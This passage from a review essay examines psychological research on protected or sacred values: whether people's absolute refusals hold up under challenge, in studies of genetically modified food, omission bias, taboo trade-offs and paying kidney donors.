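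Participants also became less willing to accept a policy as the number of occurrences rose. Baron and Leshner found no difference between protected and ordinary values in how much the number mattered, although a comparison among 29 people could easily miss one. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the size of a violation is irrelevant. They also count against the idea that people were just rounding small risks down to zero, because someone who did that would not care whether the risk was to one dolphin or 125.

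The order of the questions had a large effect. People with protected values accepted 36 percent of the policies when they rated the policies first, but only 18 percent when they stated their values first. Baron and Leshner suggest that participants tried to be consistent, but managed it mainly when the value questions came first. If so, people's willingness to violate a protected value depends partly on whether they have just declared it.

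### Are they "strong opinions, weakly held"?

Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held," meaning that people back down when challenged in various ways.

The figures don't fully support the second half of the verdict. Participants kept about 90 percent of their absolute answers in the first experiment and two thirds of the 51 tracked answers in the fourth. In the third experiment, the overall decline was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants gave up their absolute answers around half the time only in the experiments with very low risks, where such changes are hardest to interpret.

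The results do support the more modest claim that researchers should not take a first answer as final. Baron and Leshner were mostly interested in surveys for public policy, where it helps if even some respondents turn out to be willing to trade. They think that asking the same people to find counterexamples, imagine conflicts and consider small risks might work on most protected values, but they point out that they never combined these methods in their experiments.

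Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin (2007), in *What's bad is easy*, draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same data. They note that every experiment left a "hard core" of protected values, often a majority, and suspect that emotion explains who gives way. On their account, people find it easy to judge a proposal that provokes strong anger or disgust, so challenging them about it will achieve little. They may welcome help thinking through a proposal that provokes only moderate feelings, because it is difficult to judge.

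In their own first study, 248 people recruited through a student newspaper in Oregon each read 11 of 22 short scenarios. In one, a car company declines to fix a fatal defect because the repairs would cost too much. In another, an insurer charges black customers more than white ones. Four scenarios were harmless versions of bad ones, such as an insurer that charges smokers more. Participants said how much they disapproved and rated possible reasons, including disgust, anger, lack of information, and conflict between good and bad features.

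People found the scenarios they disapproved of most and least the easiest to think about. Among the 13 scenarios that drew above-average disapproval, the correlation between disapproval and difficulty was −0.80, so the worse a proposal seemed, the easier it was to think about. Among the other nine, the correlation was +0.82, so difficulty rose with disapproval. Logging an old forest to find a treatment for multiple sclerosis fell in the middle.

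This pattern might mean that hard thinking softens people's disapproval. To test this, Lichtenstein and her co-authors gave three of the scenarios to 719 students in Texas. Some students had to remember a seven-digit number while they read, and others read the sentences in scrambled order. Neither had much effect on how strongly they disapproved. In another experiment with 274 people, telling participants to think hard rather than let their feelings flow made almost no difference. The researchers therefore prefer the explanation that people who see that something is terrible don't need to examine the details.

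Telling people to think hard may not be enough to change their answers, though, if nobody also tells them to look for an exception. The participants in Oregon and Texas already knew what benefits each proposal offered, and nobody asked them to imagine better ones. Baron and Leshner's participants changed their answers mainly when they had a specific counterexample in mind.

Rushing people may make their answers more absolute. According to PsyPost's *Moral absolutism explains support for bans better than conservative or liberal ideology*, Goyal and her colleagues put some participants under time pressure, and they agreed more with morally absolute statements than those with no time limit.

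Lichtenstein and colleagues also had trouble using survey questions to separate real taboos from ordinary disapproval. They measured people's reactions in six ways, including agreement that they would not approve "no matter how high the benefits" and the smallest saving they would accept in return for approving. Across the scenarios, all six measures were strongly correlated with one another, from 0.86 to 0.99. People who demanded savings of tens of millions of dollars disliked the proposal more than people who demanded tens of thousands, although nobody could save either amount on an electricity bill.

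People who give the absolute answer might just be expressing intense dislike. But these correlations compare average reactions to different scenarios, so they can't be used to determine whether an individual absolutist differs from someone who is merely very opposed. The two groups did differ in Lim and Baron's survey, including on whether more violations are worse.

### The dispute over genetically modified food

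Researchers dispute whether people who say they absolutely oppose genetically modified food mean it literally. *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) reports a survey of 859 Americans matched to the population by age, gender and income. Of the 803 who gave consistent answers, 64 percent opposed genetically engineering plants and animals. Of these opponents, 71 percent agreed that it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks." Those who agreed also felt more disgust than other opponents when they imagined someone eating the food.

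Scott and her co-authors concluded that arguments about risks and benefits would not sway many of these people. In a pilot study, they had some participants rate ten arguments for the technology before answering the question about prohibition. Two of the arguments described large benefits for the global poor, such as preventing blindness from vitamin A deficiency. Of those who read the arguments first, 29 percent gave the absolute answer, compared with 35 percent of those who answered first, a difference that was not statistically significant.

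These results are compatible with Baron and Leshner's, although the paper mentions a possible conflict. If the 337 people compared were split about evenly between the two groups, the true effect could be anything from a small increase to a drop of about 16 points, a range that includes the 14-point drop in Baron and Leshner's fourth experiment. The challenges also differed, because people in one study read others' arguments while people in the other had to think of their own.

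Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, object that people are bad at predicting how they would react in a world very unlike their own. They ask whether child prostitution should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits. Nearly everyone would say yes and would struggle to imagine any benefits, even though they oppose it precisely because it harms children. Similarly, someone who believes that modified food causes cancer may be unable to take seriously a question that assumes it is safe.

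Gray and Schein also reanalyzed the original data. Among absolutists, the people who saw the greatest risks were the most in favor of legal restrictions, and this link was somewhat stronger for them than for everyone else. Disgust predicted little once perceived risk and anger were taken into account. Gray and Schein take this as proof that the supposed absolutists care about consequences after all.

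It does show that absolutists connect the issue with harm. But a person can oppose child prostitution because it is harmful and also refuse to allow it at any price, so believing in harm does not rule out a protected value. Opposition could also lead to the belief in harm. As Scott and colleagues point out, people who already dislike a technology tend to judge it riskier. To find out whether absolutists would change their minds if the risks disappeared, researchers would have to get them to imagine a case without those risks.

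Royzman's group came closest to doing this. Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017) had already questioned the role of disgust in *What lies beneath?*, which found that absolutist opponents of genetically modified food stood out for how easily strange events creeped them out, a reaction the paper treats as a kind of fear. The group then ran five studies of the survey question itself. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?* reports that most apparent absolutists misunderstood the question, could not validly answer it, or both. When the researchers clarified the question and screened out people who could not validly answer it, almost no absolutists remained. When they helped opponents imagine a world in which modified food was safe and useful, most of these opponents were willing to welcome it.

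This is the best evidence that many absolute answers can be overstatements. It fits Baron and Leshner's finding that people seldom look for exceptions unprompted, and it suggests that giving people more help in imagining exceptions has a bigger effect. Screening out someone who cannot imagine safe modified food makes sense when counting people who would reject it even if it were safe. But in a real debate, she may be as hard to persuade as a true absolutist, because she will not believe the evidence. Food is also an unusually favorable case for this argument, since many people's main worry is that modified food will make them ill. Opponents of racial discrimination in insurance may not have a comparable factual belief that a researcher could ask them to set aside.

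In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples from three countries, 1,599 people in all. Among opponents of the technology, 81 percent in the United States, 87 percent in Germany and 93 percent in France said it should be prohibited whatever the risks and benefits. Those who said this were more likely than other opponents to say that the amount did not matter and that the practice would be wrong everywhere. They were also less willing to eat the food and more willing to campaign against it.

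These links show that the answer is more than random confusion, because it would not predict people's willingness to campaign if they had just misread the question. But the links don't show that people mean the answer literally. Someone convinced that the food is dangerous would have good reason to avoid it and campaign against it, even if she would accept it once it was proven safe.

A German survey offers a way to estimate how loosely people agree with such statements. In *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023) scored people from zero to three by how many absolute statements they accepted, instead of using a single yes-or-no classification. They gave opponents three statements against engineered crops and supporters the same three statements reversed. For example, supporters had to say whether the crops should be allowed no matter how great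 the risks and how small the benefits.

Opponents accepted 2.29 of the three statements on average. Supporters accepted 1.42, although two thirds of them had said they only tended to support the technology. It is hard to believe that many lukewarm supporters would allow a crop that was sure to cause a disaster. Lukewarm opponents accepted 1.97, which is similarly surprising. Some people evidently agree with absolute statements to show which side they are on.

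Opponents scored higher than supporters at every level of intensity, so loose agreement does not explain the whole gap. Strong opponents averaged 2.65 and strong supporters 1.43, though there were only 14 strong supporters. Jauernig and colleagues also asked everyone about the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway train would kill one worker and save five. Two thirds of opponents and 79 percent of supporters found diverting the train acceptable. So most people who opposed engineered crops, often in absolute terms, accepted one person's death for a large enough benefit.

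## Varying the amount of harm

Researchers can supply a possible exception, rather than asking people to think of one, and vary the amount of harm it involves. For example, someone who would wipe out two species of fish to save twenty might refuse to wipe out ten, or might refuse only at nineteen. People who weigh harms against benefits should have a limit somewhere in that range, while people with an absolute rule should refuse however small the harm is.

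### The threshold question

In Ritov and Baron's dam problem, opening a dam would wipe out two species of fish but save 20 others. Participants first say whether they would open it. They then give their threshold, the largest number of species they would be willing to make extinct by opening it.

To get an index that normally runs from 0 to 1, researchers divide the threshold by the harm that doing nothing would cause:

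index = threshold ÷ 20

A person who would kill at most five species scores 0.25, and one who would not kill any scores 0. Someone who only wants to lose as few species as possible should accept killing up to 19, for a score of 0.95. Other problems work the same way. In one, diverting a food convoy to a larger refugee camp would save 1,000 people, but 100 would die in the camp it was heading for.

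Only an index of zero clearly indicates quantity insensitivity, although researchers usually interpret any low index that way. Suppose a woman thinks that killing a species is twice as bad as letting one die. If 20 species are at risk, she will open the dam to save them as long as doing so kills no more than ten, which gives her a score of 0.5. If 200 are at risk, she will accept up to 100 extinctions and score 0.5 again. She pays close attention to quantity, and her score reflects only the extra weight she gives to harm she causes.

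Changing the number of species at risk would also help identify a fixed penalty that someone attaches to killing any species at all. Suppose a second woman treats killing species, however many, as equivalent to losing ten extra species, and otherwise counts every extinction the same. With 20 species at risk, her threshold is ten, the same as the first woman's. With 200 at risk, it is 190, and her score rises to 0.95. Someone with a strict rule against killing species would score zero both times.

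### Omission bias

People with low thresholds show what psychologists call omission bias, a greater reluctance to cause harm than to allow it. Whether this is really a bias is disputed. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) cite the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who holds that the difference between acts and omissions has no moral relevance in itself. Anyone who accepts a constraint against killing would disagree. *Nudging Immunity*, an article in favor of vaccinating children by default, uses the word "bias" but grants that the tendency might survive careful reflection.

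In three experiments, *Protected values and omission bias* found that people with protected values showed more omission bias than others, as Baron and Spranca's theory predicts. There was weaker evidence that people with protected values disregard the number of harmful acts, with only a slight tendency to do so in two of the experiments.

The link with omission bias is also weak evidence of why people refuse to cause harm. Someone who says that causing extinctions is never acceptable, and who also refuses to open the dam, has given much the same answer to both questions. Her consistency suggests that she took the first question seriously.

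Tanner and Medin object that the threshold question detects a bias toward inaction more easily than a bias toward action. In a problem about trading forests, anyone who would give up less than 999 square miles to save 1,000 counts as biased toward inaction. To show a bias toward action, a participant would have to offer more than 1,000 square miles to save 1,000, which hardly anyone would think of doing. In an unpublished study, they and a colleague replicated the link between protected values and omission bias, but few participants justified their refusals by saying that the act was forbidden. Some thought the forests were not equivalent, because the one they would have to give up was in a national park and might have historical or sentimental value. Others felt a duty to protect parks from loggers.

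In Tanner and Medin's experiment on 78 students, those with many protected values chose to act 66 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for those with few, although acting and not acting were equally good on average. However, the experiment reversed the usual question about protected values by counting participants as having one if they said that people should take the action "no matter how small the benefits". People who consider an action compulsory would naturally tend to choose it.

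A later review, *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments* (2009), replicated the original link and argued that absolute duties to act are fairly rare because they could create infinite obligations. For example, a person can obey a rule against killing fish by staying at home, but could never finish saving every fish in danger.

Researchers also disagree about how common omission bias is. *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision* (Connolly and Reb, 2003) questioned the evidence that people refuse vaccines because they would rather let a disease harm a child than risk causing the harm themselves. Connolly and Reb surveyed 103 students and 192 other adults, and a clear majority in both groups chose to vaccinate even when the vaccine was as risky as the disease. People seemed to choose whichever option they expected to regret less if it turned out badly, and few mentioned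 action or inaction when explaining their choice.

A meta-analysis of 21 samples, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), supports a middle position. It found an average omission bias of 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide margin of error (0.14 to 0.77) and some signs that studies without an effect had gone unpublished. The effect was stronger when people judged how wrong or blameworthy someone was than when they made decisions. People make a decision in the dam problem, so the bias may be weaker there.

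### Two ways of asking about the same dam

Connolly and Reb had asked about several levels of risk rather than a threshold. Bartels and Medin (2007), in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, tested whether this changes how people with protected values respond. They gave 74 students the problems about the dam, the convoy and the forests. Half the students answered the threshold question. The others got a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would open the dam if doing so killed 2, 6, 10, 14 or 18 species. Their score was the highest level of harm they accepted, as a share of the harm from doing nothing, and could range from 0 to 0.9.

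Students who had more protected values relevant to the three problems had lower scores with the threshold question (r = −0.57) but higher scores with the list (r = 0.38). The table shows the average score for each problem.

| Problem | Threshold question: no protected value | Threshold question: protected value | List: no protected value | List: protected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
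| Forests | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Convoy | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

The differences for the convoy were not statistically significant, perhaps because 78 percent of the students had a protected value for human life, which left few students without one for comparison. The students also answered questions about three unrelated values, including jailing people for their political views. These answers did not reliably predict their scores, so a general preference for strict rules probably doesn't explain the results.

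Bartels and Medin think the two formats draw attention to different things. "Would you open the dam?" makes people consider whether they should cause any extinctions at all, and those with a protected value are especially likely to balk. A list of five possible death tolls implies that some trades are acceptable, which leads people to work out which trades do more good than harm. Those who care most about fish then have the most reason to save as many as they can. They compare this to an heirloom. Its owner may be reluctant to sell it at any price, but if she does sell, her respect for it may make her hold out for the best price.

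They admit that this account is circular without independent evidence of what people attend to. It also doesn't obviously explain why students without protected values had lower scores with the list than with the threshold question. And a list doesn't always make people accept trades. According to *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall*, a paper on vaccine information, Ritov and Baron's original vaccine problem also asked about a series of risks, from 0 to 10 deaths per 10,000 children. The disease killed 10 per 10,000, yet in many experiments of this kind people rejected vaccines that were safer than the disease.

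Baron raised a different objection, which Bartels and Medin report in a footnote. A student who scores 0 or 0.9 might have a preference about acting and be ignoring the numbers. Someone who feels a duty to rescue the fish upstream would answer yes to all five questions and get the highest possible score for quantity sensitivity, even though the death toll made no difference to her. Someone who only wants to minimize extinctions would answer the same way, because killing 18 species to save 20 is still a net gain. A sixth question could separate the two by asking whether to open the dam if doing so would kill 25 species.

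If Baron is right, the study is weaker evidence about quantity than it appears. It still shows that students who gave the same absolute answer could look unusually strict or unusually willing to trade, depending on the format. But only 37 students answered each version, so the size of the reversal is uncertain. By a rough calculation, the true correlation for the list could be from about 0.06 to 0.63.

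### When some harm is unavoidable

In the dam problem, people can always avoid causing harm by doing nothing. *Moral choice when harming is unavoidable* (Berman and Kupor, 2020) removed that option in six studies with a total of 2,152 participants. In the first study, one group chose between feeding 100 families without touching the rainforest and feeding 500 families by razing an acre. Another group had to raze either one acre to feed 100 families or two acres to feed 500. Both groups were deciding whether to raze one more acre to feed 400 more families. When people could leave the forest untouched, 46.1 percent chose to raze the extra acre, compared with 78.4 percent when they had to raze at least one.

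The same thing happened in other settings. The table shows how many people accepted the additional harm.

| Additional harm and benefit | Harm avoidable | Some harm unavoidable |
|---|---|---|
| Raze an acre of rainforest to feed 400 more families | 46.1% | 78.4% |
| Take one more dying child off life support to save money for cancer research | 28.6% | 69.9% |
| Give $1 more to the opposing political party's side to give $2 more to one's own | 35.1% | 67.5% |
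| Make a half-inch hole in the ozone layer, or widen one by that much, to feed 3 million more children | 21.6% | 61.5% |
| Push one more person in front of a trolley to save three more | 25.5% | 59.3% |

The political donations involved real money. Registered Democrats and Republicans chose how to split a donation between two groups, each working to elect one party's presidential candidate, and Berman and Kupor carried out the choices of people who won a raffle. The effect therefore probably doesn't depend on the choices being hypothetical. However, the sums were only a few dollars, and in a separate test people rated a donation to the other side as only mildly harmful to the country, so few participants can have felt that they were breaking an absolute rule.

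These comparisons may be confounded because, when harm was unavoidable, the first unit of it usually brought less benefit than the second. The first acre fed 100 families and the second fed 400, so people may have chosen two acres because they fed more families per acre. Berman and Kupor therefore added a version of the trolley study in which the first push saved three people and the second saved only two more. Here 38.6 percent chose to push two people, still more than the 25.5 percent who would push one when they could avoid pushing anyone. The gap was much smaller, though, so the second unit's greater benefit probably explains part of the effect.

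A fixed loss for destroying any rainforest, however little, would produce this pattern. Suppose someone measures gains and losses in families fed. She sets the fixed loss at K = 350 and adds a loss of c = 100 for each acre destroyed. The gain from the extra acre is 400.

- If the forest is untouched, the acre costs 350 + 100 = 450, which is more than 400, so she refuses.
- If she has to raze an acre anyway, both plans include the fixed cost. The second acre adds only 100, which is less than 400, so she accepts.

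If razing an acre fed between 100 and 450 more families, she would refuse to raze the first acre but agree to raze the second. If it fed 500 more, she would agree to raze the first too. So a person can refuse the first acre and accept the second even though a large enough gain would persuade her to raze either one.

Ignoring the amount of harm is also compatible with a strict rule about one's own acts. Someone with a rule against destroying rainforest would refuse to destroy the first acre whatever the benefit. If she had to choose between two plans that both destroy rainforest, the rule wouldn't help, so she might choose the one that feeds more people. Someone else might treat any amount of destruction as equally bad but accept it for a large enough benefit. Researchers would have to keep increasing the benefit of destroying the first acre to tell the two people apart.

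Berman and Kupor suggest, as a third explanation, that people who have to break a principle anyway want the violation to be worth it, much as people spend more money to justify what they have already spent. In the ozone study, participants who could not avoid harm put more emphasis on getting enough benefit from it. But they gave these reasons after choosing, so they may have been justifying their decision. Berman and Kupor also speculate that people would be more reluctant to commit a second violation a month after the first than moments later. If so, the fixed cost would have more to do with deciding to cause harm than with losing an untouched forest, because the forest would still be damaged a month later.

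In their last study, participants were asked specifically about protected values. Of the 396 participants, 76.2 percent said that cutting down rainforest trees was unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. All participants then made two choices, in varying order, about whether to raze an acre to build four more water-treatment plants. Among those who had said cutting was unacceptable, 42.0 percent razed the acre when they could have left the forest alone, and 67.1 percent razed another acre when they already had to raze at least one. Among the other participants, the figures were 68.4 and 74.0 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

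The 42 percent may be the most important figure here, because these people had just said that no benefit could justify cutting down the trees, and then agreed to do it for four water-treatment plants even though a harmless alternative was available. In one of Baron and Leshner's experiments, people were less willing to accept risks to a protected value if they had stated their values first. Berman and Kupor's participants also stated their values first, and many still accepted a loss that was certain. Some may have seen clean water as a matter of human life, which would make this a tragic trade-off, but they had already ruled out every benefit, including saving lives.

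The 67.1 percent is hard to reconcile with lexical priority. If saving rainforest took priority over everything else, an absolutist would choose to lose one acre instead of two, no matter what losing the second acre would achieve, but at most a third of the absolutists made that choice.

Berman and Kupor's study doesn't establish their further conclusion that people with protected values stop being insensitive to quantity when harm is unavoidable. Someone who thinks that the first acre breaks the rule and the second makes things no worse (c = 0) would gladly take the extra water-treatment plants. Her choice would show that she cares about the number of plants, but she could still be indifferent to the number of acres. A better test would offer the same number of plants for either one acre or two, with the two-acre option slightly cheaper.

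### Neglect of quantity for ordinary goods

Even if absolutists ignore quantity, many people also ignore it when thinking about things they would readily trade. *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods* (Baron and Greene, 1996) reports 11 experiments on this insensitivity and distinguishes three forms of it. A review by Baron gives an example of each form from other research.

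One reason answers may change little with the amount of harm is that people respond weakly to numbers. People asked about car safety devices would pay only about 20 percent more to prevent 12 injuries per 100,000 people than to prevent four. Another is embedding, in which people value a thing less if they have just valued something larger that includes it. Separate groups offered about the same amount for disaster preparedness in general as for rescue equipment and staff alone. But people who had first priced preparedness in general offered much less for the rescue equipment and staff.

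In the third form, people would pay less to protect several things together than the sum of what they would pay to protect each one. People would pay little or no more to keep loggers out of three wilderness areas than out of one. Yet people who were told that one or two areas were already safe offered just as much to protect the next, so people did not think that protecting one area was enough.

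Baron and Greene tested two explanations for this insensitivity to quantity, and their results supported neither. The first was that people treat the question as a request for a charitable donation, which would do about the same amount of good whatever the size of the problem. But telling participants that the size of the project was fixed, and that it would go ahead only if enough people were willing to pay their share, made no difference. The second was that people have a limited budget for public goods. Such a budget should not restrict how much compensation they demand for a loss, but their demands were also insensitive to quantity.

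The best-fitting explanation was that people respond to how important a type of good seems and give little weight to how much of it is on offer. Baron and Greene's participants said they would pay about the same for a device whether it prevented one death per million drivers or ten. Quantity affected their answers more when it was harder to overlook, for example when they had to choose the size of a budget cut themselves before saying what they would pay to prevent it.

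This kind of inattention can look like a fixed first cost. Suppose a driver would pay $100 to prevent four injuries and $120 to prevent 12. Her answers fit a fixed amount of $90 plus $2.50 per injury, although she presumably has no moral rule about the first injury. To test whether the $90 reflects a real preference, a researcher could reverse the question by naming a sum of money and asking how many injuries a device would have to prevent to be worth it. If the preference is real, both questions should give the same rate per injury. When Baron and Greene tried this with road deaths, the two rates were very different.

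Answers that barely change with quantity are therefore poor evidence of an absolute value, especially if each person considers only one amount. *Contingent Valuation Surveys* describes a 1986 report by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that people would pay little more to clean up every lake in Ontario than to clean up those in one small part of the province. Kahneman argued that earlier researchers had missed the problem because they asked the same people about both amounts, which makes the difference hard to overlook.

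Saying that a larger violation is no worse than a smaller one is stronger evidence of absolutism when the person has compared the two directly. But this answer still does not reliably identify an absolutist, because about half the time, Lim and Baron's ordinary opponents, who were not absolutists, also did not agree that more violations are worse.

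## Describing the same exchange differently

Researchers can also keep the amounts the same and change only how they describe an exchange. Suppose a logging company offers a town $5 million for its forest. It could describe this as a purchase of the trees, or as a children's hospital paid for with timber. If people reject the offer under the first description and accept it under the second, the wording may have swayed them, but so may learning that the money would pay for a hospital, which the first description left out.

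### Why a price can offend

Fiske and Tetlock trace the offense to the kind of relationship people think is involved. They draw on Fiske's theory that people organize social life in four basic ways.

| Relationship | How people treat each other | Comparisons that make sense | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communal sharing | They share without keeping count | Who belongs and who doesn't | A family looking after a sick child |
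| Authority ranking | Those below defer to those above | Who or what comes first | A drill sergeant and recruits |
| Equality matching | They take turns and return favors | How many turns someone owes | A car pool |
| Market pricing | They trade at agreed rates | Ratios, such as a price per pound | Buying food |

Each kind of relationship allows more arithmetic than the one above it. Members of a car pool can count turns, but they have no agreed way to value one person's turn above another's. Fiske and Tetlock imagine a woman who asks to join a car pool of four and drive every eighth day instead of every fifth, because she owns a Mercedes. The others would have to decide whether a ride in her car is worth 1.6 rides in theirs. People make comparisons like that whenever they shop for a car, so the others must be bothered by her treating a shared arrangement as a market rather than by the math.

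People mind most when someone puts a price on a communal relationship, as a mother would if she billed her child $30 an hour for nursing. They mind much less when someone gives away something they expected to be sold. Cultures also differ over which kind of relationship governs which exchanges, so a sale that is taboo in one place may be routine in another.

This account could explain why someone who refuses to sell a forest might still give it up for something other than money.

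Some people will pay extra to avoid thinking about prices. In *The price of not putting a price on love*, McGraw, Davis and colleagues studied purchases for weddings and funerals. People chose expensive, high-quality items over cheaper ones that they found equally appealing, spent less effort looking for lower prices, and were less willing to haggle. They were willing to spend money on symbols of love but avoided weighing that love against the money.

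### Outrage at someone who considers the trade

Tetlock and colleagues measured how people react to taboo trade-offs. They used "moral outrage" to mean a mixture of anger, harsh judgments of the offender's character, and a wish to punish both the offender and anyone who lets the offense pass.

For their first experiment, they recruited students from campus political groups and identified 34 liberals, 30 conservatives, 14 Marxists and 12 libertarians with consistent views. The students judged five routine trades, such as paying a house cleaner, and nine taboo ones, including buying votes, body parts and the right to adopt an orphan. Outrage averaged 4.48 on a seven-point scale for the taboo trades and 2.68 for the routine ones.

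The libertarians were hardly offended by the taboo trades, and their comments suggested that they were angry instead at people who want to ban such deals. Marxists were more offended by the routine trades than any other group was. Liberals also objected more than conservatives to paying for doctors and lawyers. These differences fit the idea that each community sets its own limits on what money may buy, although the sample included only 12 libertarians.

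The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a price, because the taboo trades differed from the routine ones in other ways too. They were illegal, for example, and some could harm people outside the deal. Someone might object to buying votes simply because it corrupts elections.

In the second experiment, each of 228 participants read one version of a story about Robert, a hospital director. In some versions, Robert had to choose which of two dying boys would get the one liver he had. In others, he could spend $1,000,000 to save Johnny, a five-year-old, or use it for other hospital needs, such as better equipment and higher salaries to attract talented doctors. Robert either found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it very difficult and made it after long thought. The table shows the average outrage at his decision on a scale from 1 to 7.

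| Choice | What Robert did | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnny or $1,000,000 | Spent the money on the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Johnny or $1,000,000 | Saved Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Johnny or another boy | Saved the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |
| Johnny or another boy | Saved Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |

People thought better of Robert if he agonized over choosing between two boys, but worse of him if he hesitated between a boy and money, even if he ended up saving the boy.

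Tetlock and colleagues take this as support for their view that considering a taboo trade-off is itself an offense. A simpler explanation is that people use Robert's hesitation to judge his character. A director who takes a long time to turn down the money was presumably tempted by it and might take it next time. Either way, the experiment measured what people thought of someone else, so it can't show whether they would have refused the money themselves.

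Tetlock and colleagues also looked for moral cleansing, in which people exposed to a taboo trade-off try to reaffirm their values. In the first experiment, they asked the students whether they would volunteer to fight a fictitious ballot measure to legalize the sale of adoption rights. Liberals and conservatives were both more willing if they had just judged the taboo trades (5.68 and 5.46 out of 7) than if they had not yet seen them (4.35 and 4.48). In the second experiment, people who had read about Johnny and the money were more willing to help an organ-donation campaign than those who had read about the two boys (4.88 versus 4.06).

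Thinking about a taboo trade-off may make people feel tainted. But as Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge, the list of trades may have made the ballot measure seem more threatening, and the story about the money may have made finding resources for sick patients seem more urgent. People would then have had a practical reason to volunteer.

People can feel strongly about a choice without finding it hard. Hanselmann and Tanner's *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* proposes that sacred values can make decisions easier by ruling out some options. In two experiments, the difficulty of a decision and the negative emotions it aroused followed different patterns across taboo, tragic and routine trade-offs.

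### Making a taboo trade-off look tragic or routine

People often go along with a taboo trade-off when someone redescribes it as tragic or routine, according to *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003). Robert could have presented Johnny's case as a tragic trade-off between lives by saying that spending the money on new equipment and better doctors would save other patients. He could also have made it sound routine by calling it one of the budget decisions that every hospital makes.

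If a person accepts the tragic version, that counts against her having a protected value in the strict sense, but it doesn't show that she would give up something sacred for money. Accepting the routine version is better evidence that she would, as long as she understood what she was giving up.

Officials who have to make such trades often have reason to obscure them. Fiske and Tetlock expect these officials to blur the trade-off, delay the decision or pass it to someone else, since explaining the trade-off honestly is probably the worst way to avoid blame. *Tetlock and Taboo*, a blog post about Tetlock's research, describes a supporting study of politicians' arguments about abortion. The more fully politicians acknowledged the other side's case, the less their own side trusted them, and they gained little approval from their opponents. They did better only with deeply ambivalent people.

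McGraw and Tetlock (2005), in *Taboo trade-offs, relational framing, and the acceptability of exchanges*, varied the apparent relationship between the people in an exchange. One of their four studies was about the Clinton administration letting major campaign donors spend a night in the White House's Lincoln Bedroom. People were less outraged when told that friends were returning a favor to friends, but this explanation did not reduce the outrage of those who already disliked Clinton. In another study, many participants said that a man should not sell a pen at any price when the offer didn't suit his relationship with the buyer.

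In *The Price of Friendship*, Johar objects that short scenarios like these draw attention to a social rule and leave out what people would normally consider. At a friend's yard sale, for instance, a buyer might wonder why the friend is selling. If the friend needs money, the buyer may offer more than she would pay a stranger, whereas McGraw and Tetlock's participants expected to pay a close friend less. Asking what John *should* do also invites people to recite the rule. Johar notes that people often sell things of sentimental value on eBay.

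The sales on eBay show that some people will put a price on such things, but the sellers may not be the people who would tell John to keep his pen. Answers like "not at any price" are especially weak evidence of a non-negotiable value, because participants lose nothing by telling an imaginary man to turn down money.

McGraw, Schwartz and Tetlock (2012), in *From the Commercial to the Communal*, studied organizations that people expect to put their community first. In the first study, 32 students rated marketing strategies for either a church or a credit union. They found rebranding much less acceptable for the church (3.47) than for the credit union (5.53), but free child care about equally acceptable for both (5.82 and 5.67).

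Later studies tested whether churches and drug companies could make commercial practices less upsetting by describing them in communal terms. This worked particularly well when people weren't paying close attention to the organization's motives, or when the product met a real need. But when people were alert to attempts to persuade them, communal wording became less effective and openly commercial reasons became more effective.

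This makes it risky to treat acceptance as proof that a value was negotiable. If a drug company's talk of community mainly persuades people who haven't asked why it talks that way, those people may not have recognized the exchange as a sale. They would probably notice the sales pitch if they thought about it longer, so their acceptance is weak evidence of what they would want on reflection.

### Paying for kidneys

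Paying kidney donors is taboo when people describe it as selling body parts, but it could save thousands of lives. In 2018, about 95,000 Americans were waiting for a kidney, and nearly every country banned payments to donors.

According to *Tetlock and Taboo*, 90 percent of the people Tetlock asked opposed markets for organs and for adoption. Their main objections were that the rich would get the organs and babies, that the poor would sell out of desperation, and that there might be non-market solutions. Tetlock then asked them to suppose that the poor received vouchers, that everyone had a generous guaranteed income, and that every other method had failed. 60 percent still objected. If both figures are shares of everyone surveyed, a third of the opponents changed their minds.

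These safeguards change the deal as well as its description. The people who changed their minds had evidently meant something like "not while the poor are desperate", which they couldn't express when answering a simple question about organ markets. The 60 percent who didn't may have had an absolute rule, other objections that Tetlock didn't address, or trouble believing in the imaginary safeguards.

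In *Paying for Kidneys?*, Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019) varied the number of lives at stake. They surveyed 2,666 Americans chosen to match the adult population by age, sex, race and education. Each person compared the current ban on paying kidney donors with one of eight payment systems. In these systems, either a public agency or the patient receiving the kidney paid the donor $30,000 or $100,000, in cash or in another form such as tax credits or tuition vouchers. People said which system they preferred at five levels of supply, from 19,000 transplants a year (about the number at the time) to 38,000 (roughly enough to meet the annual demand).

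| Response as the number of transplants rose | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Always in favor of paying donors | 46% |
| Always opposed | 21% |
| Opposed at first, then in favor | 18% |
| In favor at first, then opposed | 4.5% |
| Changed more than once | 11% |

The smallest of these groups may have disliked the trade itself and thought more of it was worse. The five levels always appeared in ascending order, which could have encouraged people to change their answers in a regular pattern. But in a separate survey, where each person saw only one level, support rose with the number of transplants at about the same rate.

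People who opposed payment at every level do not necessarily have a protected value. Elias and colleagues model a person's view of a payment system as

U = P + gQ,

where P is how she feels about the system itself, Q is the number of extra transplants, and g is the value she puts on each one. She supports the system if U is above zero. Suppose Q is measured in thousands and g is 1. If P is −10, she will change sides once there are more than 10,000 extra transplants. If P is −25, she would need more than 25,000, but the survey stopped at 19,000, so she would say no all five times. She has a price, but even enough kidneys to meet the whole annual demand would not reach it.

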